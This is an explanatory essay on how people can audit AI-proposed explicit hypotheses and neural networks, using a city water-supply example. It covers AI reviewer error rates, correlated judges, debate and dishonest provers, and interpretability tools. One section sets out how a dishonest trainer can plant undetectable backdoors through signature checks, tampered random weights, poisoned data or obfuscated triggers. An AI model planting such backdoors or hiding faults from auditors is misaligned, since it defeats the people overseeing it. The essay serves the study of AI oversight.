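A specification is much shorter than the proof that a system meets it, but not always much shorter than the system itself. The abstract specification of the seL4 kernel had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. A claim about one kind of harm is far shorter. For example, "the risk of illness after a shutdown is at most 0.02" fits on one line.

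Such a line is short because it uses definitions from elsewhere. The formal problems on a leaderboard run by Lean need at most a page or so of additional definitions, because most terms are already in Mathlib, a large shared library that mathematicians have built and reviewed. New problem statements go through a careful review, and a program checks the solutions. There is no comparable library of definitions for a city, so someone has to define "illness", "shutdown" and "resident", and decide whether a commuter who drinks from an office tap is a resident.

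Suppose the city lists 40 harms and needs 25 lines for each, including definitions. At 200 lines an hour, the reading would divide as follows:

| Text | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| Proof checker | 400 | 2 hours |
| General rules and exceptions in the template | 2,060 | 10 hours |
| Table of facts | 200,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Proof about the rules and exceptions | 47,000 | None, if the checker is sound |

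An engineer could read the first three in about two and a half working days. There are still too many facts to read in full, and in a subject with few general rules there would be too many other assumptions as well, however short the specification is.

The city could shorten the specification further by forbidding a warning sign instead of the harm. The rule "The pressure never falls below 1 bar at any tap" needs no definition of illness, and it rules out contamination under both the leak and the backflow hypotheses. But this rule also forbids many harmless actions. In the town, where the pressure is always low when the pump is off, it would forbid every shutdown unless there were a second pump. It would also not rule out contamination at the treatment works, which can reach every tap at full pressure.

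People also cannot tell from a list of 40 harms whether it is complete. Many cities disinfect their water with chloramine, which is safe to drink but dangerous if it enters the blood of a patient on kidney dialysis. A city that switched to chloramine could validly prove that the change met all its limits on infection, even if nobody had warned the dialysis clinics.

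## Can AI reviewers read in people's place?

An AI reviewer can read much more than a person can and report faults that nobody thought to specify. If it cites the line it objects to, an engineer or a program can often confirm the fault. But the engineer learns little when the reviewer reports nothing, because current reviewers miss many faults, and a second reviewer tends to miss the same ones. A debate between two AI systems may let the engineer judge a text she can't read in full, though the guarantees for debate depend on the kind of claim.

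A checker tests only the conditions that people give it. An AI reviewer that has learned about dialysis from medical texts might also check whether a city that switches to chloramine has warned its dialysis clinics. But if the reviewer finds no fault, that doesn't settle the claim the way a proof accepted by a sound checker would. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of AI-assisted research in economic theory, warns that a reviewer's failure to break a claim shows only that the attempts so far have failed.

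### Old flaws in Firefox

Engineers and outside researchers have examined the public code of the web browser Firefox for about two decades. In early 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for faults in the code and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more security bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists some that had been in the code for 15 and 20 years.

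Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos found in Firefox as high-severity. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had suggested that many were minor, because the official notice credited only three flaws to Claude. Mozilla later explained that those three came from separate, earlier reports by Anthropic, and that it had grouped the 271 with other bugs under a few collective entries. According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla also thinks an elite human researcher could have found all 271. If so, the AI system's main advantage was how much code it could examine closely.

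Mozilla had tried using older models to look for bugs, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, so it can discard any it can't reproduce. Engineers still had to fix every bug, and more than 100 people contributed code.

The first search ended with bugs still in the code, and the second, which used better tools as well as a better model, also left some behind. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla's engineers write that they have not yet found them all.

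A fault in a hypothesis is often harder to confirm than one in a browser. Many security bugs make the program crash or misuse its memory, which a test can detect. But a water model that omits chlorine still runs normally.

### Detection rates and false alarms

In 2024, OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Much stronger models still miss real bugs and report false ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave AI agents chains of 20 requests for changes to real software, each needing about 400 lines of code changes. Models asked whether a finished piece of work was correct gave the right answer 53 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Telling the agents once after each failure that the work was wrong, without further detail, raised the share of chains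 they completed from 51 to 59 per cent, so they could repair some faults they hadn't found by themselves.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an AI reviewer on 110 faulty and 150 correct answers to short programming problems. The faulty answers had already passed the visible tests, so their faults were harder to find than most. The reviewer caught 10.7 per cent of the faulty answers in one reading. With eight readings, it caught 30 per cent but also flagged 16 per cent of the correct answers.

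These rates depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions. In one sample of 56 faulty programs, adding a sentence that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number flagged from 10 to 25. Dong also tested steps of scientific programs. When the task description covered the whole research problem, the reviewer often objected that a single step did not solve it. A description that focused on the step reduced false alarms, but the reviewer then caught fewer faults.

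Checking mathematical proofs involves a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a reviewer that checked each step separately flagged all ten invalid proofs in a set of 21, including some that ordinary AI reviewers had repeatedly accepted. But it also failed to pass three of the 11 valid proofs. Those three relied on unstated conventions.

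| Text under review | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs, 8 readings by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short programs, 20 readings by models from three families | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Steps of scientific programs, whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Steps of scientific programs, one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Research-level proofs, checked step by step | 10 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

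Longer texts are harder for AI reviewers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI reviewers on whole mathematical papers whose authors had later corrected errors. After eight readings, the reviewers had still missed about 40 per cent of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some of these may be real errors the authors never noticed.

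Asking AI reviewers to read more strictly doesn't remove the trade-off between missing errors and rejecting correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts that helped small models detect most errors in proofs also led them to reject up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts made models reject more correct programs. Even a strong model can make both kinds of error on the same set of proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 faulty proofs and rejected 95 sound ones. Nearly half of the faulty proofs it accepted contained an unjustified leap.

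False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If Dong's rates for eight readings applied to the city's million mechanisms, and one in a thousand were faulty, the reviewer would flag 300 of the 1,000 faulty mechanisms and about 160,000 sound ones. At one minute per flag, the engineer would need almost 2,700 hours to check them, more than half the time it takes to read the whole model. The reviewer would still have missed 700 faults. On the template's 2,060 lines of rules and exceptions, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 330 false alarms, which she could check in less than six hours.

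### Reports that cite a line

The explicit form makes it quicker to sort true reports from false ones. If a reviewer reports that line 41,207 gives the probability of contamination as 0.02, while the city's incident file gives 0.2, a program can confirm both numbers immediately, and the engineer only has to decide which is right. If the reviewer reports that no node represents chlorine, a text search can confirm it. The engineer can then add the node and see how much the risk changes, but she needs evidence from outside the model about what chlorine does.

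Dong's system applies this principle to scientific reports. A report must cite the file and passage each number came from, and a program checks the number against that source. In one test, such a program flagged all 49 cases in which a report, its results file and its log disagreed, but none of 25 results that were wrong in the same way in all three places. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. In a test on faulty datasets, a program with fixed rules flagged 92 of 140, the AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112, so using both helps even where the program finds more faults.

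An AI reviewer can also sort the warnings that another program produces. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best method at one company separated real bugs from false alarms with 93 to 94 per cent accuracy. But sorting can't find bugs the other program missed.

AI reviewers are less reliable when they judge whether a formal text means what its authors intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) had AI models audit mathematical problems written in Lean. The models caught most errors but raised many false alarms. They were much better at detecting mismatched definitions than at judging whether the formal version kept the meaning of the original. So a reviewer with access to the hospital's reporting rules might well notice that "illness" means a hospital case, but it might be less likely to notice that the council meant its 0.02 limit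 to apply to the whole city instead of to each household.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer seems an obvious way to catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 10 per cent. In between, the share that both miss is

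m² + ρ · m · (1 − m),

where m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For a model with 1,000 faults and m = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 29 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The two middle values come from real AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models which of two answers was better and compared their errors. Ten votes from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing between two answers is a different task from finding a fault in a causal graph, so the table only illustrates how much correlation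 can matter.

AI systems may share errors because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. If textbooks discuss leaks far more than backflow, the sampler and both reviewers may all favor the leak hypothesis. If one model both writes and reviews a hypothesis, whatever made it leave out chlorine may also make it miss the omission. Hossain and colleagues did not establish why errors are correlated, though one common type of preference training did not raise the correlation in their tests.

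Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and equally accurate:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of five-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 4 per cent. They would choose the same one of the four wrong options in a quarter of those cases, or 1 per cent of all questions, so chance agreement is 65 per cent. If the models actually agree on 86 per cent, their similarity is (0.86 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.6. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

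Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy partly explains this, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges, but a weaker link remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, one judge rated a small model from its own family above a more accurate model from another company. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These results come from multiple-choice questions and do not show what causes the similarity.

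Later studies agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 300 models, also found that more accurate models share more errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

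n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time, with the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. People often disagree on these items too.

AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

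Using a different model as a reviewer can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation. Two reviews by the model that had written the texts found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from the other model's ability rather than its independence. Song also had to exclude one set of records of uncertain origin. A more diverse panel isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the errors became more independent, but a majority vote of three leading models was still right slightly more often.

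Before the city relies on a pair of reviewers, it can test whether they miss the same faults. Its engineers could plant 100 faults in a copy of the model and count how many both reviewers miss. The test may understate how often both would miss a real fault, because the engineers can plant only faults they can think of.

### Debate

In a debate, one AI system defends a claim, another challenges it, and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 for questions that people can't judge directly. The two systems narrow their dispute to a point small enough for the person to check.

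Suppose the defender claims that every mechanism in the city's model agrees with the city's records. It divides the model into ten parts and claims that each part agrees. The challenger picks the part it thinks is wrong, and the defender divides it into ten again. After six rounds, they are arguing about one mechanism out of a million, perhaps the rule for a pipe that the model lists as plastic. The engineer looks up the pipe and decides the debate after seeing only 60 smaller claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a dispute over a large change to a program narrows to which version of a library is in use.

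This method assumes that the challenger can find the fault. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest defender can claim that the number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claim that none contains a factor. Both systems can show that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can work out which. If the challenger guesses, it will probably pick a range without a factor and lose. In the city, a challenger that could show there was one faulty mechanism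 but had to guess in every round would find it in one debate out of a million.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the challenger doesn't have to find the fault. The defender, now called the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. The challenger becomes an estimator, which gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and says which. They continue with that claim until the last round, when a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover gains points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

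A prover can't gain much from a fault it can't locate. Suppose one of ten claims is false, neither system can identify it, and the estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which 0.9 is only 0.1 too low, so it gains little. If it hides the fault in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, however the estimator plays. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator can limit the average payoff to

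P(the prover's answer is correct) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here d is the number of levels of division, and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore receives less reward on average, so training should favour correct answers.

The guarantee for the honest prover assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the argument is stable. Here ρ measures stability. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ · ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most do has ρ = 4. The limit on dishonest provers holds without stability, so an unstable argument fails even if it is correct.

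The claim that all ten parts of a model are right has ρ = 10, because if each part has a 0.01 probability of error and no two errors occur together, the claim is wrong with probability 0.1. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With six levels, ρ = 2 requires 64 debates and ρ = 10 requires about a million, which is no better than guessing. The new rules therefore help little with a claim that every mechanism is right. They suit conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of which is decisive.

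The theorem also has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it uses the correct answers to construct one, so training would have to find one another way. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the right side can still lose a particular debate. An earlier version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with trained AI systems, and they leave open how to handle systematic errors in the human judgements.

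They suggest that future debates might require Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where one false step can invalidate the argument, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For the city, a checker could confirm that a risk follows from the hypothesis, while the two AI systems debated whether contamination requires a leak. The hypothesis states that rule in one line, so the point in dispute would be clear, and a water test might settle it.

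## Does an explicit hypothesis then offer more than an opaque neural network?

An explicit hypothesis offers more for most kinds of inspection. An engineer can find a written claim, change it, compare two versions of it and calculate what an intervention would do, none of which she can do reliably with a neural network of the same size. The advantage is smaller for proofs, because programs can already prove limited claims about networks with millions of weights. It disappears wherever a hypothesis contains deliberately scrambled code or large neural parts. People still dispute whether explicit hypotheses could match the accuracy of large networks on a subject as complex as a city.

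Suppose the city trains a neural network with 32 million weights to forecast illness from its records. That is as many numbers as the million-node graph needs with full probability tables. The engineer would have these options:

| Operation | Explicit hypothesis | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find where a claim is stored | Text search at any size, if the names are sound | Partial readouts of concepts, even in large language models |
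| Change one claim alone | Edit one line | Edits to single facts, with side effects that need testing |
| List differences between versions | Line-by-line comparison at any size, if names and order stay fixed | Comparison of behaviour or concepts on chosen inputs |
| Trace a claim to its evidence | Recalculate the posterior without a record, where the likelihood is computable | Retrain without the record, or approximate |
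| Compute an intervention | Replace one mechanism, then calculate exactly or simulate | Reliable only if the training covered such interventions |
| Prove a bound | Certified counts for circuits of up to a billion clauses | Proofs for networks of up to 138 million parameters, mostly about small changes to one input |
| Find a counterexample | Search that can use the conditions written in the rules | Search that follows the network's sensitivity to each input |

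### Finding a claim and changing it

A text search of the graph can find the line that sets the probability of contamination at 0.2 when there is low pressure and a leak. The network has no such line, but researchers can read some of the concepts a network is using while it produces an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers measured how small changes in these numbers affect the words the model later produces, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. This gave them a pattern of activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. The lens lists the words whose patterns are strongest at a given moment.

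For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence.

The patterns that the lens detects never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the network's activations, but they have a large effect on the model's answers. For a typical concept, they accounted for 6 to 7 per cent. When the researchers replaced that part with the matching part of another concept, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the rest instead, at the same strength, this happened in only 5 per cent of trials.

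An auditor could still miss a lot. The basic lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, usually a word or part of one, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A network can also use information that the lens doesn't show. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. With the city's network, the engineer might see "leak" and "contamination" but not the rule that connects them, or she might see neither.

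Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2025, do show connections. Each graph traces how a network's internal features contributed to a single answer, so the engineer would need another graph for the next household. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". A written hypothesis, however, might not reveal that the sampler was trying to deceive anyone, because it contains only what the sampler wrote down.

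Changing a claim is much simpler in the graph than in a neural network. If the engineer lowers 0.2 to 0.1, the risk under the leak hypothesis falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and every other mechanism stays the same. Researchers can also edit single facts in a network, and have made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But a weight usually contributes to many answers, so they have to test for side effects without a list of the answers the edit might affect.

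### Versions, evidence and interventions

If the city retrains its network from a different random start, almost every weight will change even if the forecasts hardly do, so a list of changed weights is useless. The Anthropic researchers compared concepts instead. After the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, words for the assistant's own reactions, such as concerns about safety, appeared in the lens while the model was still processing a user's message. This difference is informative, but the researchers could see it only on the prompts they chose.

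With explicit hypotheses, the engineer can calculate how much one record matters. Suppose one record is a clean water test from a district with low pressure and sound pipes. This result has a probability of 1 under the leak hypothesis and 0.8 under the backflow hypothesis. Without the test, the odds of a leak to backflow would be 5.6 to 3 instead of 7 to 3. The leak hypothesis would have a posterior of about 0.65, and the averaged risk after a shutdown would be 0.041 instead of 0.037.

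To get the same information about the network, the city would have to retrain it without the test, and random variation between training runs could easily change the result more than removing one test does. Approximations that take less compute only estimate what retraining would show. But the explicit calculation is also limited, because it covers only the hypotheses the sampler has found.

Interventions are where an ordinary forecasting network can be most misleading. Suppose four out of five pump failures in the records happened during floods. With the pump off, people fall ill with probability 0.2 in a flood week and 0.01 in any other week. A network that sees only whether the pump is off would learn to forecast

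0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162.

But if floods occur in one week out of 20, a planned shutdown in a random week has a risk of

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195,

which is just within the council's limit of 0.02. A causal graph with a node for floods gives the second figure. A network that also receives flood reports could help to calculate it, but the engineer would have to know that she should average over floods, and she couldn't learn that from the weights. The graph gives the right answer only if its own arrows are right, but she can at least see which arrows it uses.

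### What programs can prove about networks

Programs can already prove some claims about neural networks. Most of these programs start with a range for each input, calculate the range of values that each unit in the first layer can take, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the top of the output range is below 0.02, the program has proved that no input within the starting ranges can produce a forecast of 0.02 or more.

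The calculated ranges are often too wide, though. Suppose two units both copy a reading between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but its calculated range is −1 to 1. If the program splits the reading's range in half and treats each half separately, the output's calculated range narrows to −0.5 to 0.5. Further splits narrow it more, but the number of cases can double with each input or unit the program has to split.

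Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one incorrect result. However, almost a third of the problems concerned networks with only about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Some benchmark designers had also removed the easiest problems, so the 94 per cent isn't a general success rate.

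| What the network does | Claim to prove | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns aircraft of collisions | The warning obeys a stated rule over a range of situations | 13,000 | 5 |
| Certifies the safety of control systems | The safety condition holds in every state within set limits | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | The settings stay close enough to the grid's physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
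| Classifies images with a small transformer | Tiny changes to an image don't alter the answer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifies images with VGG-16 | Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the answer | 138 million | about 150,000 |

How many inputs can vary, and by how much, matters as much as the number of parameters. The claims about every state of a control system involved at most six inputs. In the claims about small transformers, a type of network that language models also use, each colour value could change by at most 1/255. The city's network is within the table's range of sizes, but a claim about every possible combination of readings from 200,000 households would be far broader than these claims.

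The power-grid benchmark is closest to the city's problem. The programs have to show, for example, that the power flowing into each junction nearly matches the power flowing out, even when demand changes slightly. Other benchmarks test whether a larger input always leads to a larger output, like the requirement that adding a leak never lowers the risk of contamination. Engineers can therefore check some meaningful properties of a network without understanding how it works.

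Networks can contain the same hard puzzles that graphs can. One benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer. With its method, the puzzle with 300 valves and 1,000 safety rules would need a network with 1,000 + 2 × 300 = 1,600 hidden units. The benchmark's own puzzles have at most 100 variables.

Certificates are a clearer advantage for explicit hypotheses. The competition does not yet require a certificate for each proof, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors. But two researchers created it with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months, and users might not want to rely on such code without a certificate. With explicit hypotheses, people can already use verified checkers to confirm a count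 without having to trust the program that found it.

A proof about the network also establishes less. It can show that the forecast stays below 0.02, but the engineer must still accept or reject the whole network as a guide to the city. A proof about the graph rests on separate premises she can dispute one by one, such as the rule that contamination requires a leak.

Finding a counterexample, an input that makes a neural network break a rule, is easier than proving that none exists. A program can calculate how sensitive the output is to each input, then change the inputs to bring the output closer to breaking the rule. This search can still miss counterexamples, and one benchmark includes some designed to be hard to find this way.

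### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change a model's output by slightly altering its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect, assuming that certain problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

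The first method works for any model and uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one with a public key. Suppose a contractor adds a signature check to the city's network. The network makes normal forecasts unless the last digits of the gauge readings form a valid signature for the other digits, in which case it reports no risk. An auditor who tests the network has no practical way to find such readings, even with the full list of weights. She might notice the signature check itself, however, because this method doesn't hide it.

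The second method hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can use the agreed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers, drawing the weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input reverses the network's decision. In one version, telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as solving problems that underlie modern cryptography.

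This result means that an efficient program for proving that networks resist small changes to their inputs must usually fail on honestly trained networks of this kind, even if they are perfectly robust. The program can never prove this for a backdoored network, because a small change does reverse that network's decision. If it often succeeded on honest networks, it would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

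Goldwasser and colleagues call the second method a proof of concept. Practical networks also train their inner layers, and the theorem doesn't show that the backdoor would survive this. The city could defend itself by supplying the random numbers, or by adding noise to the readings if it knew that the backdoor relied on changes smaller than the noise. Further training may not help, because the researchers also show that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under the usual training method.

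A backdoor is easier to recover if the attacker can only add false examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the network has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacks with a simple secret succeeded about as often as the defender could reconstruct them. When the secret was too hard to learn, both the attack and the reconstruction failed. The defender still has to get examples of the trigger, which may be difficult. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights.

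### Hidden triggers in explicit programs

A signature check would stand out in the city's 60 lines of general rules. A longer program could hide one through obfuscation, which rewrites code so that people can't work out how it does what it does, without changing what it does. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker plants a trigger in a function and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. They use a strong form of obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works for logic circuits in general, even circuits of manageable size. Circuits are explicit because anyone can read each gate, so explicit form alone does not prevent hidden triggers.

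The limit on inspecting obfuscated programs is not exactly the same as the limit for networks with tampered random numbers. Recognising a trigger is a different task from detecting a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues write that this form of obfuscation is not strong enough to make a backdoored model indistinguishable from an honest one. Scrambled code would also look suspicious in a water model, whereas unreadable weights are normal in a neural network.

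Restricting the form of the hypothesis gives more protection. Christiano and colleagues found that for decision trees of manageable size, defending against triggers is easier than learning the tree. The city could similarly require every hypothesis to use only a short list of approved operations and have a checker reject any hypothesis that uses others. It can't restrict an ordinary neural network in the same way without changing what the network can learn.

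The table of facts needs a separate check, because a pattern could be hidden in its 200,000 rows, as it could in random weights. The city can compare the table with its records of which pipes are made of lead, but there is no record of what a random weight should have been. If the hypothesis contains a neural network at the contamination node, that network's weights have the same problem.

### The dispute over accuracy and readability

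Bengio and colleagues argue that a causal graph of many simple mechanisms can be easier to interpret than one large network and at least as accurate. Their claim is plausible for subjects with compact laws but less certain for a subject like a city, where many facts follow no general rule.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 online essay, argues against looking for a more readable alternative to neural networks. It claims that networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn about, rather than because they use matrices. It also argues that matrix operations would be the easiest to understand of the known ways to build general intelligence, including brains, and that any other system with the same abilities would probably be at least as inscrutable.

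One reply to the essay was that if researchers could fully interpret a network, they would have a high-level program that does the same work, so such programs must exist and people could try to build them directly. The response was that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, many neural networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, but the tree may be enormous, and learning it directly could take longer than the sun will last.

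Another reply was based on chess. Programmers hand-wrote readable rules for judging positions, and these worked reasonably well until stronger neural networks replaced them, so the example supports both sides. A third objection was that networks add their own difficulties, for instance by storing many concepts in overlapping patterns.

The water example suggests that the essay is right about facts, since no format removes the 200,000 household records, but underestimates the effect of form. A template separates those records from the 60 lines of rules, whereas a network mixes facts and rules in the same weights. The essay's defenders have a stronger argument about search, since nobody has yet used machine learning to find such a template for a real city. The Scientist AI plan tries to address this by having neural networks do the search. This avoids the slow methods in the decision-tree example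 but remains untested at the size of a city.

A compromise would allow neural networks where no short rule is accurate enough. Suppose contamination depends on complicated chemistry, and a network with five inputs and 13,000 parameters predicts it better than any written rule. The engineer could still read most of the hypothesis, including the graph around this network. A verification program might also prove an upper limit on the network's output across its full input range, since the network is about as large as those used for aircraft warnings. But if every mechanism needed such a network, she could read only the graph's arrows and names.

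Making networks easier to audit can also cost accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include figures for image classifiers whose designers trained them to resist small changes:

| Largest change to each colour value in training | Images classified correctly | Correct and proved resistant to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The two networks have the same basic design. An explicit hypothesis that is slightly less accurate than the best available network might therefore still be more accurate than a network that people can audit equally well.

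A direct test would be to train an explicit model and a neural network on the same records until they were equally accurate. Researchers could alter the records so that both models learned the same faults, such as the false rule that contamination always needs a leak, and then count how many faults auditors found in each model within the same time. Neither *PoE-World*, which tested programs on predicting and playing games, nor the verification competition, which tests only neural networks, makes this comparison. The experiments on apartment prices come closer. People who saw the formula were worse at correcting its serious error, so it isn't safe to assume that auditors will do better with explicit models. But the participants had no tools for searching or testing the formula.

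### The networks behind the hypotheses

Even if every hypothesis is readable, the networks that propose and use them are not. A backdoor in the town's sampler could make it omit the backflow hypothesis whenever the records contain a certain pattern. The engineer could not then check that hypothesis's weight, because she can check only the hypotheses she receives.

The inference machine in the Scientist AI plan poses a more immediate risk because its answer can decide whether an action goes ahead. If it reported a risk of 0.01 for the town, the engineer could average over the two written hypotheses, get 0.037, and reject the answer. For the city, an exact calculation may be impossible, and a simulation might take hours. The council can wait that long before a planned shutdown, but a guardrail that has to judge thousands of actions a minute would have to rely on the network's answer for most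 of them and check only a sample against the hypotheses.
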